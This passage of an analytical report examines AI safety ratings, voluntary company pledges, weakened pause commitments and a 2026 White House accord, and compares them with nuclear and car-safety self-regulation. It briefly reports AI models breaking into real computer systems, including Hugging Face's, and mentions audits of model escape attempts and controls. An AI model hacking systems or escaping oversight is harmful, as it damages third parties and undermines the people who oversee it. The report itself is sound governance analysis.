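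IBM sells mainly to other businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy. The four companies in the index that focus on business customers averaged 68, far above the rest. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the risk, so it has more reason than an ordinary chatbot user to ask where the training data came from. The index gave IBM a way to prove its openness about such matters to customers who already cared about them.

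The largest developers behaved differently. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a very high one.

That is plausible, but the scores do not prove it. The five companies could also have similar scores because they have similar legal advice, competitors and trade secrets. All of them have reasons to hide how they build their models, including lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Meta let its score fall by 29 points, which would be surprising if it were trying to stay away from the bottom.

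Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company values it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, an index will mostly help companies that already want to be open, and its effect on the others could be small or temporary. The four frontier developers in the table (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 44.5 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Their latest average was therefore lower than their first, though the 2025 indicators were stricter.

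The index's best result on a safety matter concerns model weights. If someone steals a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's safeguards. Most of the American developers had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their weights. Wan and colleagues cite a study which found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made such commitments had published nothing about how they protected their weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the size of the effect. They also do not show that any company improved its security, but outsiders can now at least ask whether the measures are adequate.

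There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. The nearest substitute is *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which applies 24 of Stanford's indicators to 41 models or groups of models. It covers only pretraining, not the later stages in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also relies on documents instead of asking companies for reports, so it cannot repeat the 2024 test of what companies will reveal when a rater asks.

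### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Coverage has grown from six companies to nine. The grades get wide publicity. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), for example, reported Anthropic's first place and the industry's poor results overall.

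The index's 37 indicators cover six subjects: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety here means preparing for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. The evidence for the July 2026 edition included public documents, news reports, test results, and a 35-question survey of the companies.

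Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the subjects they knew best. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged the experts' grades in each subject. A company's overall score is the average of its six subject scores. The table compares the institute's figures for the last two editions.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
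|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The index may still have helped, since safety practice might have deteriorated further without it. Scores may also have fallen because the experts expected more of companies as their models became more powerful.

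Some grade changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped by 0.03, from just above 2.3 to just below it. One new expert had joined the panel, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Either change could move a score by that much even if OpenAI had not changed its practices.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The subject grades help to explain the larger changes in ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Meta a D- for information sharing and a D+ for its safety framework. By July 2026, those grades had risen to D+ and C-. Meta's grade for current harms, the subject closest to real outcomes, fell from D+ to D-.

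So Meta rose mainly because it published more and wrote a better framework. Reviewers also gave it some credit for testing its models more, which would be a change in procedure. The index may have encouraged these improvements, but the institute's own report mentions two other possible causes. Meta had changed its leadership, and several companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

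The fall in Meta's grade for current harms is also ambiguous. The institute added both of its new indicators to that subject, so the grade may have fallen without Meta's products becoming more harmful. Reviewers mentioned a jury's $375 million verdict against the company over children's safety.

xAI had an F for current harms in both editions, so that subject does not explain its decline. Its largest losses were in governance, where it went from D to F, and information sharing, where it went from C to D. These are the subjects in which a company's own answers probably matter most, and xAI had stopped answering the survey. Its practices may have deteriorated as well, since reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

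The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 also received the five highest grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may itself raise a grade. The index cannot separate these explanations, but one way to do so would be to have half the experts grade each company without seeing its survey answers.

### Can the index take credit for any changes?

The institute has claimed some success. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called five companies' participation in the survey "a win for transparency". The institute publishes the answers in full, so the survey has probably made public some information that would otherwise have stayed private.

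Participation has not grown since then, however. Five of eight companies answered the survey in December 2025, and five of nine did in July 2026. More than half of the companies completed the latest survey, as Max Tegmark remarked, but more than half had also completed the previous one.

The index puts heavy pressure on companies to have a whistleblowing policy, which explains how employees can report danger or misconduct and how the company will protect them if they do. Three of the index's four governance indicators and 16 of its survey questions concern whistleblowing. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta had given partial information, such as details in their survey answers.

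Other causes are at least as likely as the index to explain the change. California's law on frontier AI protects whistleblowers, and the Stanford index also gives a point for disclosing a whistleblowing policy. The details in companies' survey answers are easier to attribute to the index, because the companies wrote those answers for the institute.

A company's conduct can also differ from its policy. Reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising Meta. They saw similar gaps between policy and conduct at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would probably pay more attention to how the company had treated earlier whistleblowers than to its published policy.

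Changes to safety frameworks also have competing explanations. The institute praised Google DeepMind for extending its framework to cover manipulation, among other risks. But Wan and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk. The code is a more convincing explanation for this change than the institute's grade.

No developer seems to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of either index. A company might not want to admit this, because it would imply that its earlier practice was inadequate. But a company that had made an expensive improvement to raise its grade would also have a reason to publicize it.

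### What the grades leave out

The AI Safety Index has no fixed weights, so each expert decides which indicators matter most within a subject, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose a company deserves a 4 for outside testing and a 1 for the scope of its internal tests. An expert who gives outside testing three times the weight would grade the company 3.25, while one with the opposite priorities would grade it 1.75. Replacing one expert with the other would change the company's average even if its conduct stayed the same.

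Discretion also has an advantage. A company that does not know the exact value of each indicator will find it harder to collect points with little effort, and experts can ignore a policy that looks good but does nothing. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to compare over time, but also easier to game.

A more serious weakness is that the Future of Life Institute cannot check most of what companies tell it. It says it has to assume that official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

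Companies also get credit for what they say. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern signing a pledge or code, endorsing a statement, or submitting answers to a voluntary survey. One of the five is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If all indicators in a subject counted equally, that one would be worth up to 0.07 points of the overall score, which is very little but more than twice the drop in OpenAI's score.

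Rewarding companies for answering questions makes sense because a rater can do little without information. But readers will probably assume that a company with a higher grade is safer. The institute could avoid this confusion by reporting cooperation separately.

A grade can also partly reflect the law where a company is based. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published safety framework, largely reflect Chinese regulation. Such a grade may describe the companies' behaviour correctly, but it is not evidence that they acted voluntarily.

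Averages also hide important differences. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, faced questions about whether the US military had used its technology in an attack that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", but it came first in five of the six subjects, including current harms. A reader who cares most about military use would learn little from the overall C+.

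One reviewer warned of safetywashing, saying that companies promote their products as safer than others even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The index is designed to prevent this by grading against absolute standards, so the best company can still get a mediocre grade. But a company can advertise that it came first without mentioning that it got a C+.

### Does the index punish open models?

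Mistral's complaint to Axios that the index penalises open models is partly justified. One indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that lets people download the weights has much less control over this.

Mistral might point out that open weights let responsible customers add safeguards suited to their own needs without having to trust a distant supplier. But open weights also let other customers remove safeguards, so a rater can reasonably treat them as an additional risk.

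Mistral's release of its model weights does not explain most of its F, though. The institute also criticised Mistral for having no full safety framework or published governance structure and for dismissing the most serious risks. Mistral could have written a framework and answered the survey while still releasing its models openly. Alibaba, which also releases model weights, scored 0.87 against Mistral's 0.33.

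The Stanford index is a useful comparison because it tends to favour open developers. In 2025 the five companies with open models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models averaged 35. Mistral, whose main model was closed that year, scored 18 and received none of the 34 points available for explaining how it had built the model. It scored badly under two quite different systems, which suggests that a bias against openness is not the main reason for its low grade.

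### Other ratings share the same evidence

Several smaller projects also rate AI developers. SaferAI, a non-profit, scores companies' published safety frameworks on how well they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which tracked what the leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophe, but its last major update was in September 2025.

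These ratings are less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, along with evidence that SaferAI collected, although the institute's own experts decide the grades. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If SaferAI misread a company's framework, the mistake could affect both ratings, and a reader who saw them agree would be too confident in the result.

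A rating based on testing the models would provide more independent evidence. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched one that compares how well models' safeguards resist attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

### The effect on procedures and costly decisions

The best-supported effect of ratings is on disclosures, the second level of the ladder from words to outcomes. There is also a little evidence of an effect on procedures. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal processes to prepare their answers for the 2024 index. Collecting this information could help a company notice that nobody is responsible for a particular risk, but a process for answering a rater's questions does not necessarily make models safer.

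The more demanding procedures have changed little. As of July 2026, no company had tested the main models the institute assessed in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Few safety frameworks set numerical limits on risk, a problem the institute had raised in earlier editions.

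Such practices cost more than writing a report, and some could delay a release, so a strong effect of ratings would be most visible in them. The four editions came out in less than two years, which may have been too little time for companies to hire staff and plan experiments. Still, companies did publish longer frameworks during that period.

There is no good evidence that either index has caused a costly decision. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, citing security and alignment, four months after receiving almost the same score as before. While the index was grading them, several leading developers also weakened their promises to pause, even though this was likely to lower their grades.

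One way to look for a stronger effect is to check whether companies follow the Future of Life Institute's recommendations. The institute publishes a list of ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", though some would take considerable effort. For example, it wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to establish clearly who can stop a release.

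The index would deserve credit for the change if OpenAI gave up that power before a law required it and internal records showed that the recommendation had persuaded the company's leaders. By early December 2026, the institute had not published the next edition, in which experts could check whether any company had followed its advice.

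## Have AI developers kept their public safety pledges?

AI developers have a mixed record on their safety pledges. Most of the leading companies have published the documents they promised, but several have weakened their promises to stop work on a dangerous model. Outsiders cannot verify many of the other promises, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

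In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to secure the weights of unreleased models.

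The first seven companies made their promises only for models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September group made theirs only for models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies intended to keep the promises only until laws on the same subjects came into force.

The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average score for each commitment.

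| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half of the companies made no such models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
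| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the text |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The average score for securing model weights is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary but 23% in their detailed results, where Palantir gets full marks instead of zero. It is the lowest average either way.

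The first row overstates how well the companies did. A company that made no images or sound usually got a full score on the commitment to mark them, because it had nothing to mark. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep some promises. All of them reported what their models could do, but a company selling a model would advertise its abilities anyway.

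### A zero can mean silence

Wang and colleagues gave a point only when they found evidence published by the company itself. A zero could therefore mean that the company had done nothing, that it had acted without saying so, or that the researchers had missed a document. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting.

Companies have the best excuse for silence on the security of model weights, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief. But each of the three indicators on this subject was met by at least one company, so some useful disclosure must be possible. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, both said they had created a secure research environment and controlled access to it.

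A point is not proof of good conduct either. The researchers did not use news reports, leaks or outside tests, and they gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

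OpenAI's first place also has to be read with care, because a search of a company's publications would not find some kinds of failure. For example, Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened well after the period that Wang and colleagues studied, so it does not contradict their score.

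The scoring required a lot of judgement. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 scores (76%). Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children". They settled the disputed scores by discussion and published their reasons so others can check them.

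The companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

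### Why did early signatories score higher?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the July group's extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%.

These two comparisons are almost the same, because all six forum members were in the July group. The only other company in that group, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Inflection is a poor test, since most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made a company more careful.

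Belonging to the forum could help a company keep its promises, because the forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments and its members can privately share information about risks. Companies also earn credit on one of the 30 indicators for belonging to a body whose members share such information, but that indicator accounts for only about 3 points of the 34-point gap.

The members' size and business probably matter more. They train large models, employ many safety and policy staff, and get a lot of attention from journalists and officials. Some of the other signatories mainly build products on models that others trained, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's business practices better. If so, the group's higher scores are largely a selection effect. Companies that joined some environmental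 programmes early had a similar head start.

The study cannot show that signing changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed and none for companies that did not sign. The automated part of the researchers' search also covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report on each commitment, for example after six months, partly so that outsiders can see what the company did because of its pledge.

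### Six of the sixteen Seoul signatories missed their deadline

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each company made an easily checked promise to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, according to METR's list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The six missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). At least six companies therefore missed the deadline, by about ten months or more, unless they had published something that METR did not count as a framework. Four more companies signed after the summit, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks, bringing the total to 12 out of 20.

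The Seoul pledge probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before they signed, so the pledge did not cause those, but the other nine appeared afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline at least affected their timing.

The law is a weaker explanation for those three documents. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the state passed that law only in September 2025. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, and companies may have been preparing for the code of practice that would follow. Such preparation could explain why they wrote the documents, but not why several companies finished in the same week.

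Signatories were clearly more likely to publish a framework than companies that did not sign, none of which was on METR's list. This is only a rough comparison, because a company that did not want to publish a framework had a good reason not to sign. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Z.ai had no published framework even though it had signed, and that Alibaba Cloud, a non-signatory, had none either.

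### What the companies published

A company could publish a framework on time and still leave out the most demanding parts of the Seoul pledge, which were the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise to stop if it could not keep risk below them.

Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not. Omitting them does not necessarily break the pledge, since signatories could define their thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk directly.

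By METR's classification, only six companies had put the central promise of the Seoul commitments fully into writing, with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, all among the sixteen original signatories.

The other documents were often worded more loosely. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk, which does not commit it to using them. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while most of the other companies planned for catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. All twelve companies wrote about accountability, but METR's definition includes intentions to set up oversight as well as existing oversight.

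### Promises to pause became conditional

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

Some of the earlier promises were quite firm. In its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. OpenAI wrote that critical capabilities "require safeguards even during the development" of a model, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

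The companies weakened their safety pledges mainly by making them depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so openly, and only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of the protections in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic originally promised not to train or release more capable models until it had the matching safeguards. In early 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay that depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

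The companies mainly argue that if a careful developer stops alone, it gives up its lead to less careful ones, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. Anthropic argued that stopping its own training while competitors continued would not help anybody.

The argument has some merit, but a promise that depends on rivals is least likely to hold when competition is most intense. Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of carrying on with a dangerous model whatever the others do. If the rest promise to stop unconditionally and keep their word, an average of 3.6 developers will stop. If each promises to stop only if all the others do, the chance that they all stop is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, at least one developer carries on, which releases the others from their promises.

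Which kind of promise is better depends on the danger. If each developer adds to the risk, it is better for three to stop than for none to. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, the other three gain little safety by stopping. Supporters of conditional promises would point out that those three might also lose the chance to develop defences.

It is harder to say whether the companies broke the promises they made in Seoul. The signatories said their approaches might evolve and promised to explain any changes publicly, so rewriting a framework is not in itself a breach. But they also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, and they made no exception for competition. A company that released such a model because a rival had done so would be breaking that promise, unless it had first raised its own threshold, which the commitments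 do not forbid.

Because of this, people could dispute whether a developer had broken the Seoul pledge, unless it had missed the deadline. The deadline's effect is also easier to see than that of any other part of the pledge.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new pledge on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had attacked real computer systems. The pledge is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", with "super intelligence" here meaning AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

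Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four steps as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Duball, the controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and should stop it from hacking into other systems. The external auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board reviews the results.

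The companies seem to have had a large part in writing these terms. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the leaders had drafted the list of principles. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The White House announced no penalty for a company that ignored it.

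It is also doubtful that the accord led the companies to do much that was new. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that they were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had already promised them. OpenAI, for example, had introduced automatic monitoring of its models after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic had offered to admit outside evaluators. Those two companies may mostly have received public credit for existing plans.

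xAI will be a better test, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team there in July. If xAI forms a well-staffed one by the accord's deadline and gives it power over releases, the accord will be a plausible cause. It would not be the only one, since xAI's new owner, SpaceX, may have its own reasons to reduce risk.

Critics at the signing doubted that a voluntary accord could be enough. CP24 quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race could reduce the risks. Supporters can reply that Congress was at an impasse, so the practical alternative was no agreement. The accord left open the possibility that its steps would later become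 law.

### What can outsiders check?

The accord initially had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on several with them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). The table lists these deadlines and the evidence outsiders could reasonably expect to see.

| Promise | Deadline | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
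|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names its leaders | Its budget and its power to stop a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | Which records and staff the auditor can see |
| Announce a plan for safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The plan | Whether engineers follow it |
| Adopt minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless the company publishes them | How demanding they are |
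| Hold a board committee review | 31 January 2027 | Whether the company says the meeting took place | What the committee learned |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, most of which had no deadlines. A company that has no auditor on 1 January 2027 will clearly have broken its promise. But the companies only "aim" to hold the board review by its date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before an auditor has examined any models.

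The terms made public so far also don't set a standard for the audit. One company could have its auditor test every model for attempts to escape control, another could have its auditor check only that a written policy exists, and both could pass. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness, and they had no measurable effect on emissions. The AI companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as companies seeking a certificate usually do.

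The accord would be much easier to check if each company published the auditor's instructions and a summary of the findings, with security details removed. Readers could then see whether the auditor had looked at the most serious risks. The government could also ask for the full reports, although the public would have to trust the officials who read them.

Developers keep making new pledges. In December 2026 several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to ten principles for responsible development after King Charles III hosted a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). A company can get favourable publicity from a new pledge before anyone has established whether it kept its previous one.

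Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it says it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same. Such a page is the company's own account, but it gives journalists and researchers specific claims to test. It also shows where one action counts toward several pledges, so readers can avoid crediting the same work more than once.

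### Did any pledge cause Anthropic's delay?

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is the most expensive recent safety measure that a developer has publicly announced. No pledge or rating required the delay, so it is a good test of how much credit recognition deserves. The accord signed two months earlier covers controls, audits and board reviews, but not training delays. Anthropic had also just loosened its own promise to pause.

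Anthropic might still have acted partly for its reputation. Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for federal legislation, and his argument was more persuasive because his company had just given something up. The delay could also reassure customers and recruits after the summer's hacking incidents. Recognition schemes try to offer these rewards, but Anthropic could get them without joining one.

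Other motives could also explain the decision. Amodei cited security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted it. Better protection for its model weights would also help Anthropic commercially, since a thief could otherwise use or sell its most valuable product. Many employees at AI companies, including some at Anthropic, had asked for a way to slow development. The company's leaders may have believed the next model would be dangerous to train without more preparation.

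Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock-market flotation, and the timing can be read either way. A sceptic could say that the company waited until investors had paid for their shares. A supporter could reply that a newly listed company took an unusual risk by telling shareholders that its next product would be late.

Internal documents would be more informative. Recognition would deserve some of the credit for the delay if Anthropic's managers had discussed the accord or the AI Safety Index when they decided on it, but the accord would deserve none if they had decided before September on security grounds alone. An outside evaluator with an employee's access might be able to find out which happened and publish the answer, if the company allowed it.

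People also disagree about how large the sacrifice was. Amodei considered it large because the leading developers are so close together. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay halves its lead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which includes Eli Lifland, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

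Both estimates can be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gave up, and the forecasters were estimating the benefit to everyone else. The benefit is smaller because other developers keep working and Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime. An action can therefore be good evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices for safety, even if the action does little to reduce the overall danger.

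Even the six weeks are hard to verify, because outsiders cannot see when Anthropic would otherwise have started training. A company could publicly take credit for a delay that its engineers needed anyway for technical reasons. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but only its earlier training schedule could rule it out.

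## What gives a voluntary scheme force?

Nobody has yet shown that a pledge, rating or award made an AI developer do something expensive for safety. Voluntary schemes in two other industries have a better reputation. American nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. In both cases, laws, insurers or customers outside the scheme deserve some of the credit.

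### Nuclear companies inspect each other's plants

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission recommended strict government standards but also told the industry to police itself. Two months later, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

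At the time of that study, an INPO team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for a single inspection. Teams visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. They studied a plant's data for two weeks, spent two more weeks on site, and watched its operators handle simulated emergencies.

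INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, which was open to all guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive who called the private meeting "management by embarrassment".

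INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's main scholarly account of INPO, says the inspectors avoided blunt language because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which made the inspectors more candid. The disadvantage is that the public cannot see what they found.

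A bad grade also costs a company money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that covers the companies' plants, charges less for sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had left by the time of the National Commission's study. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, INPO now gives the insurer copies of its inspection reports.

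The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can also close a plant. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO does not have to carry out this threat often. King and Lenox, who contrasted INPO with the chemical industry's Responsible Care, wrote in 2000 that INPO had revealed its own assessments to the NRC only twice.

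The best-known case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. The embarrassment of further inspections and stern letters had little effect while the plant was still allowed to run. After the NRC ordered it to shut down, the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan for restarting it. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

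### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants have improved. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They also cite research finding that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, with the largest reductions at the plants that had been most at risk.

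We cannot credit INPO with all of this improvement. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident. Between 1995 and 2012, the number of companies operating plants fell from 45 to 25, and the larger companies could use good methods at all their plants. Some states began to pay owners more if their plants ran more of the time, and new wholesale electricity markets had a similar effect. The riskiest plants may also have improved most because they had the most room to improve.

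The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* offers another explanation, crediting protest movements with whatever safety culture the industry had. Members of these movements learned enough engineering and law to identify faults at particular plants. If so, INPO was partly a response to pressure that would have changed the industry anyway.

A reliable plant is not always a safe one, either. Taylor and Wolak put the cost of running a reactor at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the average wholesale price at $50 to $60. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000. That gave an owner about 75 times the usual margin, which would strongly tempt the owner to keep running a plant that should be shut down for repairs. A developer about to release a model ahead of its rivals faces a similar temptation.

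INPO did not prevent a failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity in the reactor vessel's lid. GAO (2004) described this as the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. A task force found that the owner, the NRC and the industry had all failed to learn from earlier experience. In the 1990s the NRC had compared its own assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found that the two largely agreed, but both may have missed the same problems. In 2003 INPO began special inspections for this kind of corrosion.

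INPO probably made plants safer, because its criticism of Peach Bottom led to new management and then to reforms. But nobody has measured its overall effect, and it always worked alongside a regulator with the power to close plants.

### Car buyers can see the stars

Euro NCAP published its first crash-test results in 1997. Its director of strategic development, Matthew Avery, told EUobserver that the organisation wanted to inform buyers and put pressure on manufacturers.

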